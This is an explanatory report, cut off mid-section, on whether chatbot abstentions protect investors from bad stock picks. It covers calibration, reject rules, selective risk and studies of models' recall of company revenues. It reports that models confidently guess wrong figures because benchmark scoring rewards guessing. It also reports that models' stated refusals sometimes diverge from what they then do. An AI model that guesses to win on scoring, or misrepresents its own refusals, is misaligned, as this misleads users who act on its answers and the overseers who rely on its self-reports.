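# Whether "I do not know" from an AI chatbot protects people from unreliable stock recommendations

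## What it means for a chatbot to decline a stock recommendation

Chatbots built on large language models answer questions about whether to buy or sell particular stocks, but sometimes they decline. For example, a chatbot may reply that it has too little information about the company or that it cannot give financial advice. Whether such a reply protects the person from a bad recommendation depends on what caused it and on what the person does next.

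Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to buy Apple stock, and it replies BUY. The person then asks about a company on the same exchange with a total value of $40 million, and it replies "I do not know enough about this company." The second reply may look like a sign of care, but it does not show that the chatbot had good grounds for the first. The case is invented, but Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, offered OpenAI's GPT-4o much the same choice, with the labels BUY, SELL and DNK ("do not have enough knowledge of the company"). They also cite a fall in trading volume during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors already consult chatbots when they trade.

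### Abstention, policy refusal, hedge and hold

Four kinds of reply often get lumped together, although they tell a person very different things.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Gives no recommendation because it lacks the knowledge to give one | "I do not know enough about this company to say buy or sell." |
| Policy refusal | Declines because a rule forbids the kind of request, whatever the model knows | "I'm not able to give investment advice." |
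| Hedge | Gives a recommendation together with words of doubt or a disclaimer | "Buy, but markets are unpredictable and this is not financial advice." |
| Hold | Recommends that an owner keep the shares | "Hold. The price looks fair after the latest results." |

A policy refusal carries no information about the company. A chatbot under a strict rule against stock advice would decline the Apple question as readily as the question about the $40 million company. But a policy refusal can read almost like an admission of ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched requests from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" Some targets were fictional, so the model had no answer to give, while others were real and sensitive, so it should not have answered. Models declined both kinds of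 request in superficially similar words. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes the same distinction between refusals.

Some replies give no reason for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the refusals of 16 models by their stated reason. A refusal could cite a lack of capacity (missing tools, missing access or limited knowledge), the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the request, while a "bare" refusal cited nothing. The prompts were harmful requests, not questions about shares, but the same categories apply to refusals to recommend a stock. After a bare refusal, a person asking about a small company cannot tell whether the model lacked knowledge or a rule stopped it.

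Much of the research literature uses "abstention" more broadly than the table does. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer a query. The system scores each question *x* and draft answer *y* on three scales from 0 to 1: whether the question is answerable, *a(x)*; how confident the model is in the answer, *c(x, y)*; and whether the question and answer fit human values, *h(x, y)*. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. This design suits a general chatbot, which should decline in all three situations. But it hides a difference that matters to the person reading the output, because the same refusal can come from a model with no information about the company or from one with a great deal of information and a rule against answering.

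Wen and colleagues count a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a form of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses a second model as judge, which is told to count expressions of "high uncertainty" as abstention. That may be reasonable for a question with no answer, but a person who reads "Buy, but markets are unpredictable" still has a recommendation to act on. A high abstention score on a general benchmark therefore need not mean that a chatbot withholds stock picks.

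"Hold" is advice in finance, but it can also confuse people because it sounds like doing nothing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor alert *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations* lists "hold" and "neutral" alongside "buy" as analysts' ratings, and warns that the meaning of such terms differs from firm to firm. The suitability rule of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, requires that a recommendation suit the customer. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-31*, the rule extends to explicit recommendations to hold a security. FINRA's published answers on the rule explain that a broker who stays silent about a customer's position has made no such recommendation.

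Language models produce this advisory kind of hold. In one output printed in *Fin-Bias* (2026), a model rates Bank of America "Neutral" on the grounds that the coronavirus would hurt near-term earnings but the shares were undervalued. That rating is a judgement based on claimed knowledge of the company, not an abstention.

Researchers who build trading systems do not always distinguish a recommendation to hold from an abstention. The trading prompt in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) defines HOLD as "no view today", which is closer to an abstention than to an analyst's rating. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets in which their software could convert an invalid order or an order for zero shares into a hold. A logged "hold" can therefore be advice, the absence of a view, or a failed order, and readers need to know how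 the system produced it before they can count it as an abstention.

### What a model stores and what it can look up

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model but does not produce a list of companies that the model could check. The model tends to be able to reproduce facts that recur often in the text, but often cannot reproduce those that appear only once or twice. For stock questions, a model "knows" a company when it can state basic facts about it correctly. A knowledge gap is a set of companies or years for which it cannot do so.

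The usual measure of a company's size is its market capitalisation, the price of one share times the number of shares. The company in the opening example has ten million shares at $4 each, so its market capitalisation is $40 million. When Shah and colleagues drew a smaller sample for the more expensive models, they split companies into four bands by size, the lowest below $100 million and the highest at $10 billion or more.

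A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) lists the cutoffs of the models tested: June 2024 for GPT-4.1, January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "unknown" for a small model from Mistral. Without outside help, a model with a January 2025 cutoff has no record of a profit warning issued that March. A model's knowledge can also have large gaps well before the cutoff.

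Retrieval gives the model outside help by fetching documents or web results, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. The prompt in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* works similarly. It supplies prices, news and company fundamentals, and instructs the model to use only those. Retrieval can shrink a knowledge gap, but how much it helps with a very small company depends on what is available, which may be little beyond official filings and the company's own publicity.

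A model that lacks a fact may still give a specific answer, and a specific answer that is false is called a hallucination. Shah and colleagues measured this by asking models for companies' annual revenues. They counted an answer as a success if it was less than 10% away from the true figure, as a hallucination if it was further off, and as neither if it contained no number. Apple's revenue in 2018 was $265.6 billion, so $250 billion would count as a success and $230 billion as a hallucination.

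A model is well calibrated when its confidence, or how readily it answers, matches how often it is right. If such a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. Most methods for getting a model to abstain depend on calibration. Wen and colleagues describe these methods as estimating the model's confidence in an answer and withholding the answer when the estimate falls below a threshold. If confidence does not match accuracy, the threshold lets confident errors through and blocks correct answers.

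### Odds and log odds

Studies of model knowledge often report results in log odds, which are less intuitive than percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time has odds of 80 to 20, or 4, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of 4.

| Chance of a correct answer | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
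| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

For GPT-4o, Shah and colleagues estimated that a tenfold rise in market capitalisation adds about 0.92 to the log odds of a correct revenue figure, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability, so it cannot be read directly from the 0.92. A 20% chance of a correct figure would rise to about 39%, and an 80% chance to about 91%.

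### Knowing the company and knowing where the share will go

A model can lack two kinds of information about a share. It may lack basic facts about the company, and give a wrong figure or none when asked for last year's sales. Or it may have those facts and still be unable to predict whether the share will rise. Apple's accounts, for example, are public, so investors who found them promising have already bought shares and pushed up the price. Economists disagree about how fully prices reflect public information, but when thousands of professionals follow a company, that information gives a buyer little advantage.

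Daily calls on famous companies illustrate this second kind of ignorance. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, logged Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology, from February to November 2026. A call counted as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next trading month. Holds did not count as calls. Claude's calls were right 54.0% of the time, Gemini's 53.6% and DeepSeek's 56.0%. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three said Buy 97.0% of the time. Unanimous Buys were followed by a rise more often than stock-days overall, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 points after a fall.

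Those margins are above zero, so the calls may have contained some information, but they are weak support for a confident BUY. They come from a short list of stocks in one market over nine months, and they are not adjusted for the market risk that the calls carried. Zhang did not test what the models knew about the 24 companies, but a lack of basic facts about businesses of that size is unlikely to explain the results.

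The DNK label covers ignorance about the company, not about the share's prospects. It therefore does not apply to a model that can recite Apple's revenues, even if the model has poor grounds for expecting the price to rise. That leaves only BUY and SELL. The "no view today" option in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* does cover ignorance about the price, but the model that makes the final decision is instructed to prefer BUY over HOLD when the case is bullish and SELL when it is bearish. In the opening example, the chatbot may be right that it does not know enough about the small company and still have little basis for its BUY on Apple.

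### Four links between ignorance and protection

For an abstention to protect the person who asked, four things have to hold:

1. The model lacks knowledge of the company.
2. It abstains, and does so because of that lack.
3. The person sees the abstention and understands it.
4. The person does not then act on a worse source.

An "I do not know" protects a person only if the model abstains when it does not know the company, the person understands the abstention, and the person then avoids a worse source. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds four times in five if the earlier ones did. Out of 100 questions about companies the model does not know, it abstains on 80, the person understands the abstention in 64 cases, and the person also avoids a worse source in about 51. Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for missing evidence on another, so the evidence for each step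 has to be judged separately.

Lack of knowledge is the easiest part to test because researchers can check a model's answers against company accounts. But revenue is only a proxy for knowledge of a company, since a model might give the right sales figure and still lack information about a lawsuit that threatens the business.

The cause of an abstention is harder to establish, because the reason given in a reply may not be the real one. Li and colleagues found that models' stated responses often diverged from their behaviour, as when a reply announced a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The cause matters because if a model declines when a name looks unfamiliar, or when a word in the question triggers a rule, its abstentions will match its knowledge gaps only by chance, and rewording the question could remove them.

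Some of the closest evidence on how people take a refusal comes from mental health support. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 users and clinicians and interviewed 16 of them. One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirections, which were harder to recognise inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. An investor could likewise miss an abstention buried in three paragraphs about a small company's industry. An investor could also notice it but take "I do not know enough" as a verdict that the company is bad, or as a reason to trust the BUY for Apple.

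After a chatbot declines to recommend a stock, the person still has to decide what to do with their savings. Another user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini because "at least it could guide me somehow". The interviews involved few people and were about distress, not money, so they cannot show how often investors would do the same, but they do show that some people keep looking after a refusal. Someone who goes on to read the small company's annual report is probably better off because the chatbot declined, but someone who finds a promoter's post on a message board may be worse off than with a hedged answer.

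## When declining to answer protects the person asking

Whether a person is better off with a BUY or with "I do not know" depends on how likely the BUY is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the person follows any recommendation the chatbot gives. A right one gains them *G*, a wrong one loses them *L*, and doing nothing leaves them where they were. If the chance of being right is *p*, the recommendation is worth on average

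*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Following a recommendation makes money on average only when *p*, the chance that it is right, is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain if it is right and *L* is the loss if it is wrong. With a gain of $10 and a loss of $15, the threshold is 15/25, or 0.6. A recommendation with a 70% chance of being right then gains $2.50 on average, and one with a 50% chance loses $2.50. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it is the same for a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $1,500.

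When gains and losses are equal, the threshold falls to 0.5. The daily calls that Zhang logged were right 54% to 56% of the time, so they would meet this threshold but not the threshold of 0.6.

The threshold assumes that people who get no answer neither gain nor lose money, which may be false if they turn to a worse source. If the average result of what they do after a refusal is *v*, the threshold becomes (*L* + *v*)/(*G* + *L*). For example, if they follow a message-board tip that loses them $5 on average, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4. A BUY with an even chance of being right would still lose them money on average, but less than the tip would.

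### Chow's reject rule

The threshold is a case of a rule that C. K. Chow published for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, as restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), a system should decline when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining. In the stock example, a wrong pick costs $25 compared with a right pick, because the person loses $15 and misses the $10 gain, while a refusal costs only the missed $10. The system should therefore decline when (1 − *p*) × 25 is more than 10, which again means *p* is below 0.6.

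Often nobody can quantify how much harm a refusal does, so a developer might instead cap the error rate and answer as many questions as the cap allows, or fix the share of questions to answer and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues proved that these goals lead to the same strategy as Chow's. The system ranks questions by the expected loss from answering them and answers those below a cut-off, whose position depends on the goal. If necessary, it chooses at random among ties.

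The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. A similar problem could arise with company size. Suppose a chatbot's confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of 0.8 for large companies but only 0.5 for small ones. A single threshold of 0.6 would let both recommendations through, although the small-company one loses money on average. A threshold above 0.8 for small companies would stop it.

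### Errors per question and errors per answer

Two quantities describe how a system that can abstain performs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat such a system as a pair of functions. One, *f*, produces an answer to question *x*, and the other, *g*, equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*:

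φ = E[*g*(*x*)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the questions that the system answers:

*R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) × *g*(*x*)] / φ

Here *y* is the true answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a fixed list of questions, coverage is the fraction the system answers, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined.

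The following numbers are invented. A person asks a model about 100 small companies and 100 large ones.

| | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 15 | 25 |
| Declined | 80 | 25 |
| Coverage | 20% | 75% |
| Errors per question asked | 15% | 25% |
| Errors per answer given (selective risk) | 75% | 33% |

The model's error rate is lower for small companies than for larger ones when counted across all questions, but much higher when counted only across the questions it answers. Someone about to act on a BUY for a small company has a 75% chance of being wrong. The model's 80 refusals don't lower that risk, because they were responses to other questions.

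Errors per question fall when a model declines to answer more often, even if its answers get no better. A model that answered only one question in 100 and got it wrong would have an error rate of 1% per question but 100% per answer. The per-question figure is still useful to a provider or regulator who wants to know how many bad recommendations reach the public.

With the earlier stakes of $10 and $15, the 20 answers on small companies lose $175 in total and the 75 answers on large companies gain $125. The refusals on small companies may still have helped. If the model would have been right on a quarter of the questions it declined, as it was on those it answered, answering all 100 would have cost $875, so declining 80 avoided $700 of losses. Declining the other 20 would have avoided the remaining $175. The overall selective risk of 42% hides the difference between the two groups because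 it matches neither group's error rate. The revenue tests by Shah and colleagues indicate that real models also know more about large companies, but the error rates in the table are not estimates of real ones.

### What a refusal implies about the next BUY

A person who has seen a chatbot say "I do not know" about one company may conclude that it speaks only when it has knowledge, and so trust its BUY on another. Bayes' rule gives the conditions under which that conclusion is sound. Let *k* be the share of companies in some group that the model knows. Let *a* be the chance that it gives a recommendation on a company it knows, and *b* the chance that it gives one on a company it does not know. When a recommendation appears, the probability that the model knows the company is

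*ka* / (*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*)

Some invented values show how much this can vary.

| Group and behaviour | *k* | *a* | *b* | Chance that the model knows the company, given a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies, abstention tracks knowledge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Small companies, abstention tracks knowledge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Small companies, abstention unrelated to knowledge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

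A recommendation is evidence of knowledge only if *a* is larger than *b*. It multiplies the starting odds that the model knows the company by *a*/*b*, which is 4.5 in the upper two rows. That is enough for large companies, where the odds already favoured knowledge. For small companies, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise only to 1 to 2. Although the model declines on 80% of the small companies it does not know, two-thirds of its recommendations on small companies are for ones it does not know.

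A person can learn very little about *a*/*b* from one refusal. The refusal proves that the model sometimes abstains, but a model that abstained at random, or whenever a company's name looked odd, could have given the same reply. To estimate the ratio, someone would have to ask about many companies and check separately which ones the model knew.

Even where the inference is sound, it shows only that the model has information about the company. Suppose its calls are right 55% of the time on companies it has information about and 50% of the time on others. A BUY on a large company in the top row then has about a 55% chance of being right, below the threshold of 0.6. Someone who would have ignored that BUY but trusts it after seeing a refusal elsewhere loses about $1.30 on average. The refusal may have prevented one bad purchase, of the small company's stock, but caused another, of the large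 company's.

### Why test scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual way of testing language models discourages them from saying "I do not know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. A trained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone could use those probabilities to sort valid statements from errors. They proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting, provided that its probabilities are roughly calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid answers. Sorting fails on facts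 that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

A tiny company's sales figure may likewise appear in one filing and nowhere else. The analogy to a birthday is loose, because last year's sales help predict this year's, whereas nothing similar helps predict a birthday. The theorem also applies only to a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

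Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not taught models to do so reliably because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, and an abstention scores 0, so guessing always has the higher average score. In the earlier rule, this scoring sets *L* to zero, so the threshold is also zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

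The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but 79% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 57% for GPT-5-mini. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1.5, the same ratio as $15 to $10, o4-mini would score about −95 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −15. A model that never answered would score zero, which is better than either.

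This comparison also weakens the argument a little, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini scored lower on accuracy here. Accuracy scores therefore do not fully determine what developers build. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure how much of the guessing it causes.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in each question. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 0.6 gives a penalty of 1.5 points. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such wording, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence compared with the popular leaderboards.

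The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary accuracy scoring, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of one point per error. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, each model without the safeguard scored worse than one that always abstained.

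Smaller models may respond to the wording of a prompt and ignore the confidence threshold it sets. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more often.

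Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain these results. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.037. A model offered a label such as DNK could therefore abstain often without taking the odds into account at all.

Developers can instead have separate software apply the threshold to the model's confidence scores, so that a higher threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering "I abstain". A filter tuned on famous companies could fail on obscure ones for the same reason.

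Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers, and a person who asks "Should I buy this?" seldom explains what a loss would do to them. A retired person living on savings may need a much higher confidence threshold than someone investing a small bonus. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or absent is also crude, because it counts a BUY before a 2% fall and a BUY before a 60% fall as the same mistake. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

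### FinAbstain, a design without results

*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) describes in detail how a stock forecaster could apply these ideas. The system may use only documents and prices that were public, and already in its database, at the time of the forecast. Separate AI agents study the company's accounts, the news and the price history. Another agent makes the strongest case against the forecast, and a verifier checks each important claim against its source. The system then combines the agents' probabilities for bearish, neutral and bullish outcomes.

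It also calculates an uncertainty score *U* between 0 and 1. The score rises when the agents disagree, when sources contradict each other, when repeated runs give different answers, or when the retrieved documents are barely relevant. It also rises when the combined probabilities are spread evenly across the outcomes or when recent confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy. The controller follows a simple rule:

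- If *U* ≤ θ, forecast the most probable outcome.
- If *U* > θ, abstain.

Developers would use earlier data to choose the θ that either minimises selective risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum, or minimises a combined penalty for bad trades and abstentions. When uncertainty is high, the system can also look for more evidence, take a smaller position or pass the case to a human analyst. The design treats "neutral" separately from abstention because "neutral" is a forecast about the share.

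The tables in *FinAbstain* show simulated accuracy of 68.8% at 72% coverage, against 60.6% for a version that always answers. Torres and colleagues state that they constructed these numbers to test the reporting and plots, and that the numbers do not come from an executed backtest. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, mistakenly report that abstention in FinAbstain "raised accuracy on the forecasts it did make", when the system has made no forecasts.

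Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) prove in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* that answering only the most confident share φ of cases raises accuracy by at most *s* × √((1 − φ)/φ). Here *s* is the standard deviation, across cases, of the chance of being right at each level of confidence. In the simulated results, FinAbstain's accuracy rises from 63.2% on all cases to 68.8% on the 72% it answers, so its uncertainty score would need an *s* of at least 9 percentage points. Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order cannot increase *s*, and *s* was small for the confidence signals that Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested on financial news.

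Torres and colleagues plan a study covering companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. Even a good result would not show whether the system declines to answer when it should about a much smaller company, such as one worth $40 million.

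## What models know about individual companies

Shah and colleagues asked models 197,011 questions about the revenue of 17,621 companies. The models did much better on recent years than older ones, and on large companies than small ones. They also gave more wrong figures about large companies, though this result is easy to misread.

### How the revenue test worked

Shah and colleagues asked the models, "What was the revenue of [company] in financial year [year]?" for years between 1980 and 2022. The companies were listed across 13 US exchanges, and some later went bankrupt or returned to private ownership. The researchers kept the prompt plain to imitate an ordinary investor, who is unlikely to craft an elaborate one. The models received no examples, documents or search results, and each reply could be up to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words.

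OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 answered every question. GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost more to run, so they answered a sample of 8,600 questions, covering 50 companies from each of the four size bands in every year. Shah and colleagues also tried FinMA, a small model built for finance, but dropped it because it almost always returned nothing or a number without a unit. They ran all the tests in February 2025.

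Software then searched each reply for a revenue figure and marked the reply as right if the figure was within the 10% margin, wrong (a hallucination) if it was outside the margin, or without a figure.

Shah and colleagues checked 100 GPT replies about 2010 by hand. Eighty-five contained a figure and 15 did not, and the software had handled all of them correctly. But the group without a figure includes replies that only suggest reading the annual report as well as replies that admit ignorance, so not every reply in it is an abstention.

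Some wrong answers also fall within the 10% margin by luck. Apple's revenue fell by only 2% from 2018 to 2019, so a model that gave the 2018 figure for 2019 would be marked right. Small companies' sales often change faster, so the same mistake would more often be marked wrong. This probably does not explain the link between size and accuracy, which was almost the same when Shah and colleagues tightened the margin to 5% or loosened it to 20%.

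### Recent years and older years

Llama-3-70B gave the right 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies but the right 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. The other models also did better on more recent years. Shah and colleagues expected knowledge to improve from 1995 on, because US companies' annual filings have been available online since then through EDGAR, the SEC's database. It did improve, but the 1995 result shows that models often can't recall a figure even when the filing is public.

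Companies enter and leave the stock market, so the trend could come from changes in which companies were listed. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 430 companies with records for all 43 years, and the trend remained. Models did better on these companies than on the full list, probably because companies that stay listed for four decades are not typical.

Despite the earlier rise in accuracy, all four models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. GPT-4o's official knowledge cutoff cannot explain its drop, because the model's training data runs to October 2023, by which time most companies had reported their 2022 revenue. The paper does not establish the cause. In later slides, Shah and colleagues connected their results over time to research on models' true cutoffs. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes that research, in which a team led by Jeffrey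 Cheng and Marc Marone found that a model's claimed cutoff often does not match its actual knowledge. One reason is that a recent copy of the web still contains many old pages.

Another possible reason is that companies and journalists cite a year's revenue for several years afterward to compare it with later results, so the latest years have had the least time to accumulate mentions. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on the revenue data. Whatever the cause, the dip affects the years that matter most to someone buying shares.

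### Large companies and small ones

To measure the effect of size, Shah and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that estimates how a characteristic changes the log odds of an outcome:

log odds of the outcome = α + β × log₁₀(market capitalisation) + an adjustment for the year

Market capitalisation is adjusted for inflation and enters the regression as a base-10 logarithm. β is therefore the change in log odds when a company is ten times larger, and the odds are multiplied by e^β. The regression also adjusts for the year, so it compares companies within the same year and the size effect does not simply reflect the time trend. Shah and colleagues ran separate regressions for right and wrong figures.

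| Model | Odds of a right figure, for a company ten times larger | Odds of a wrong figure, for a company ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (smaller sample) | × 2.0 | × 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (smaller sample) | × 1.9 | × 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (smaller sample) | × 4.6 | × 1.6 |

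The odds of a correct figure rise with company size for all seven models. The effect also holds among the 430 long-listed companies, although for GPT-4o it shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0. Correct and incorrect figures both become more common as company size increases, so the models must have given no figure more often for small companies than for large ones. To that extent, they held back in roughly the right places.

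Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern outside finance when they asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football teams had earned in particular seasons, using 1,676 records from the top two divisions. The odds of a right answer were about 23 times higher for the first division than for the second. A points total is no harder to understand in the second division, so the more likely explanation is that people write less about those teams. Models probably do worse on small companies' sales for the same reason.

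### Why more hallucinations can mean more reliable answers

Shah and colleagues emphasise that models hallucinate more about larger companies, and the regressions show this per question asked. But a person who has received a figure needs to know the selective risk, which is the share of such figures that are wrong. Correct figures become more common with company size much faster than wrong ones do, so an answer about a large company is probably more reliable than one about a small company. This is an inference from the published coefficients, because they did not report selective risk by company size.

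An example shows how both statements can be true. The first row below is invented, and the other two apply GPT-4o's coefficients to it.

| Company's value | Right | Wrong | No figure | Wrong, as a share of figures given | Wrong, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 10% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| $400 million | 22% | 32% | 46% | 60% | 41% |
| $4 billion | 41% | 34% | 25% | 45% | 58% |

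The model gives slightly more wrong figures about the $4 billion company than about the $40 million one. Yet a figure it gives is 75% likely to be wrong for the smaller company and 45% likely for the larger one. With GPT-4o's coefficients, reliability improves with company size, and could fail to do so only if the smaller company's chance of a right figure were already above about 85%. The margin is smaller for Llama-3-8B, which also gives wrong figures much more often about larger companies.

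The last column matters for interpreting the results over time. In their yearly charts, Shah and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong figures divided by the number of failures, where a failure is either a wrong figure or no figure. This rate was higher in the years when models were also right more often. In the example, it rises from 33% to 58% while the answers become more reliable. A high rate means that when a model fails, it tends to give a wrong figure instead of none. The rate helps in judging whether a model gives no figure when it lacks the right one, but it does not measure the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

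For each company, Shah and colleagues counted the years in which a model was right and the years in which it hallucinated. Larger companies tended to score high on both, and the researchers suggest that models are more confident about these firms. But large companies are often long-lived, and a model has many more chances both to be right and to hallucinate about a company with 40 years of records than about one with three, so shares of years would have been more informative than counts.

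They conclude in their slides that "High accuracy does not imply low risk", and that holds in the example too, where almost half the figures about the $4 billion company are wrong. They also connect the pattern to Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing. A model that guesses more readily about large companies would produce more right answers and more wrong ones. To explain how a familiar name might prompt such a guess, we would need to know what happens inside the model.

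The error rates for each size of company are unknown, because the published tables leave out the adjustments for individual years. Without those adjustments, GPT-4o's coefficients imply that, for a company worth $1 billion, it would give a right figure 7% of the time and a wrong one 22% of the time. That total answer rate of 29% is implausible, because 85% of replies in the hand-checked sample from 2010 contained a figure.

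### Investor attention, filings and readability

Market capitalisation is one sign of how much people write about a company. Shah and colleagues also looked at more direct signs of attention and at how hard a company's annual report is to read. They measured each in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely companies differ.

| Characteristic | Years covered | Change in GPT-4o's odds of a right figure, per standard deviation |
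|---|---|---|
| Users of the trading app Robinhood who hold the share | 2018–2020 | + 30% |
| Unusual attention from Bloomberg's professional users | 2010–2020 | + 2% |
| Visits to the company's filings on the SEC's site | 2003–2017 | + 8% |
| Difficulty of the annual report's language | 1994–2020 | − 7% |

The direction was the same for the other three main models. For GPT-4o-mini, an extra standard deviation of Robinhood holders raised the odds by 77%. The weak result for Bloomberg may come from the measure, which compares reading and searches about a company with their level over the previous month. A famous company that professionals read about every day would not stand out.

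These figures do not show that attention helps independently of size. Each regression included only one company characteristic and the year, and large companies tend to have more shareholders and more visitors to their filings. The samples also differ, since the Robinhood data covers 3,469 companies over three years and the readability data covers 12,822 over 27 years.

Still, going by the result for Robinhood holders, a model is more likely to state a company's revenue correctly if its shares are popular with small investors. Someone who tests a chatbot on popular shares before trusting it with an obscure one will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on the obscure one.

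### Recall of share prices

A model that is poor at recalling revenue could still be good at recalling other facts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked the same version of GPT-4o for market figures on particular dates, along with its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They wanted to warn economists that a model that seems to forecast past events may only be recalling them.

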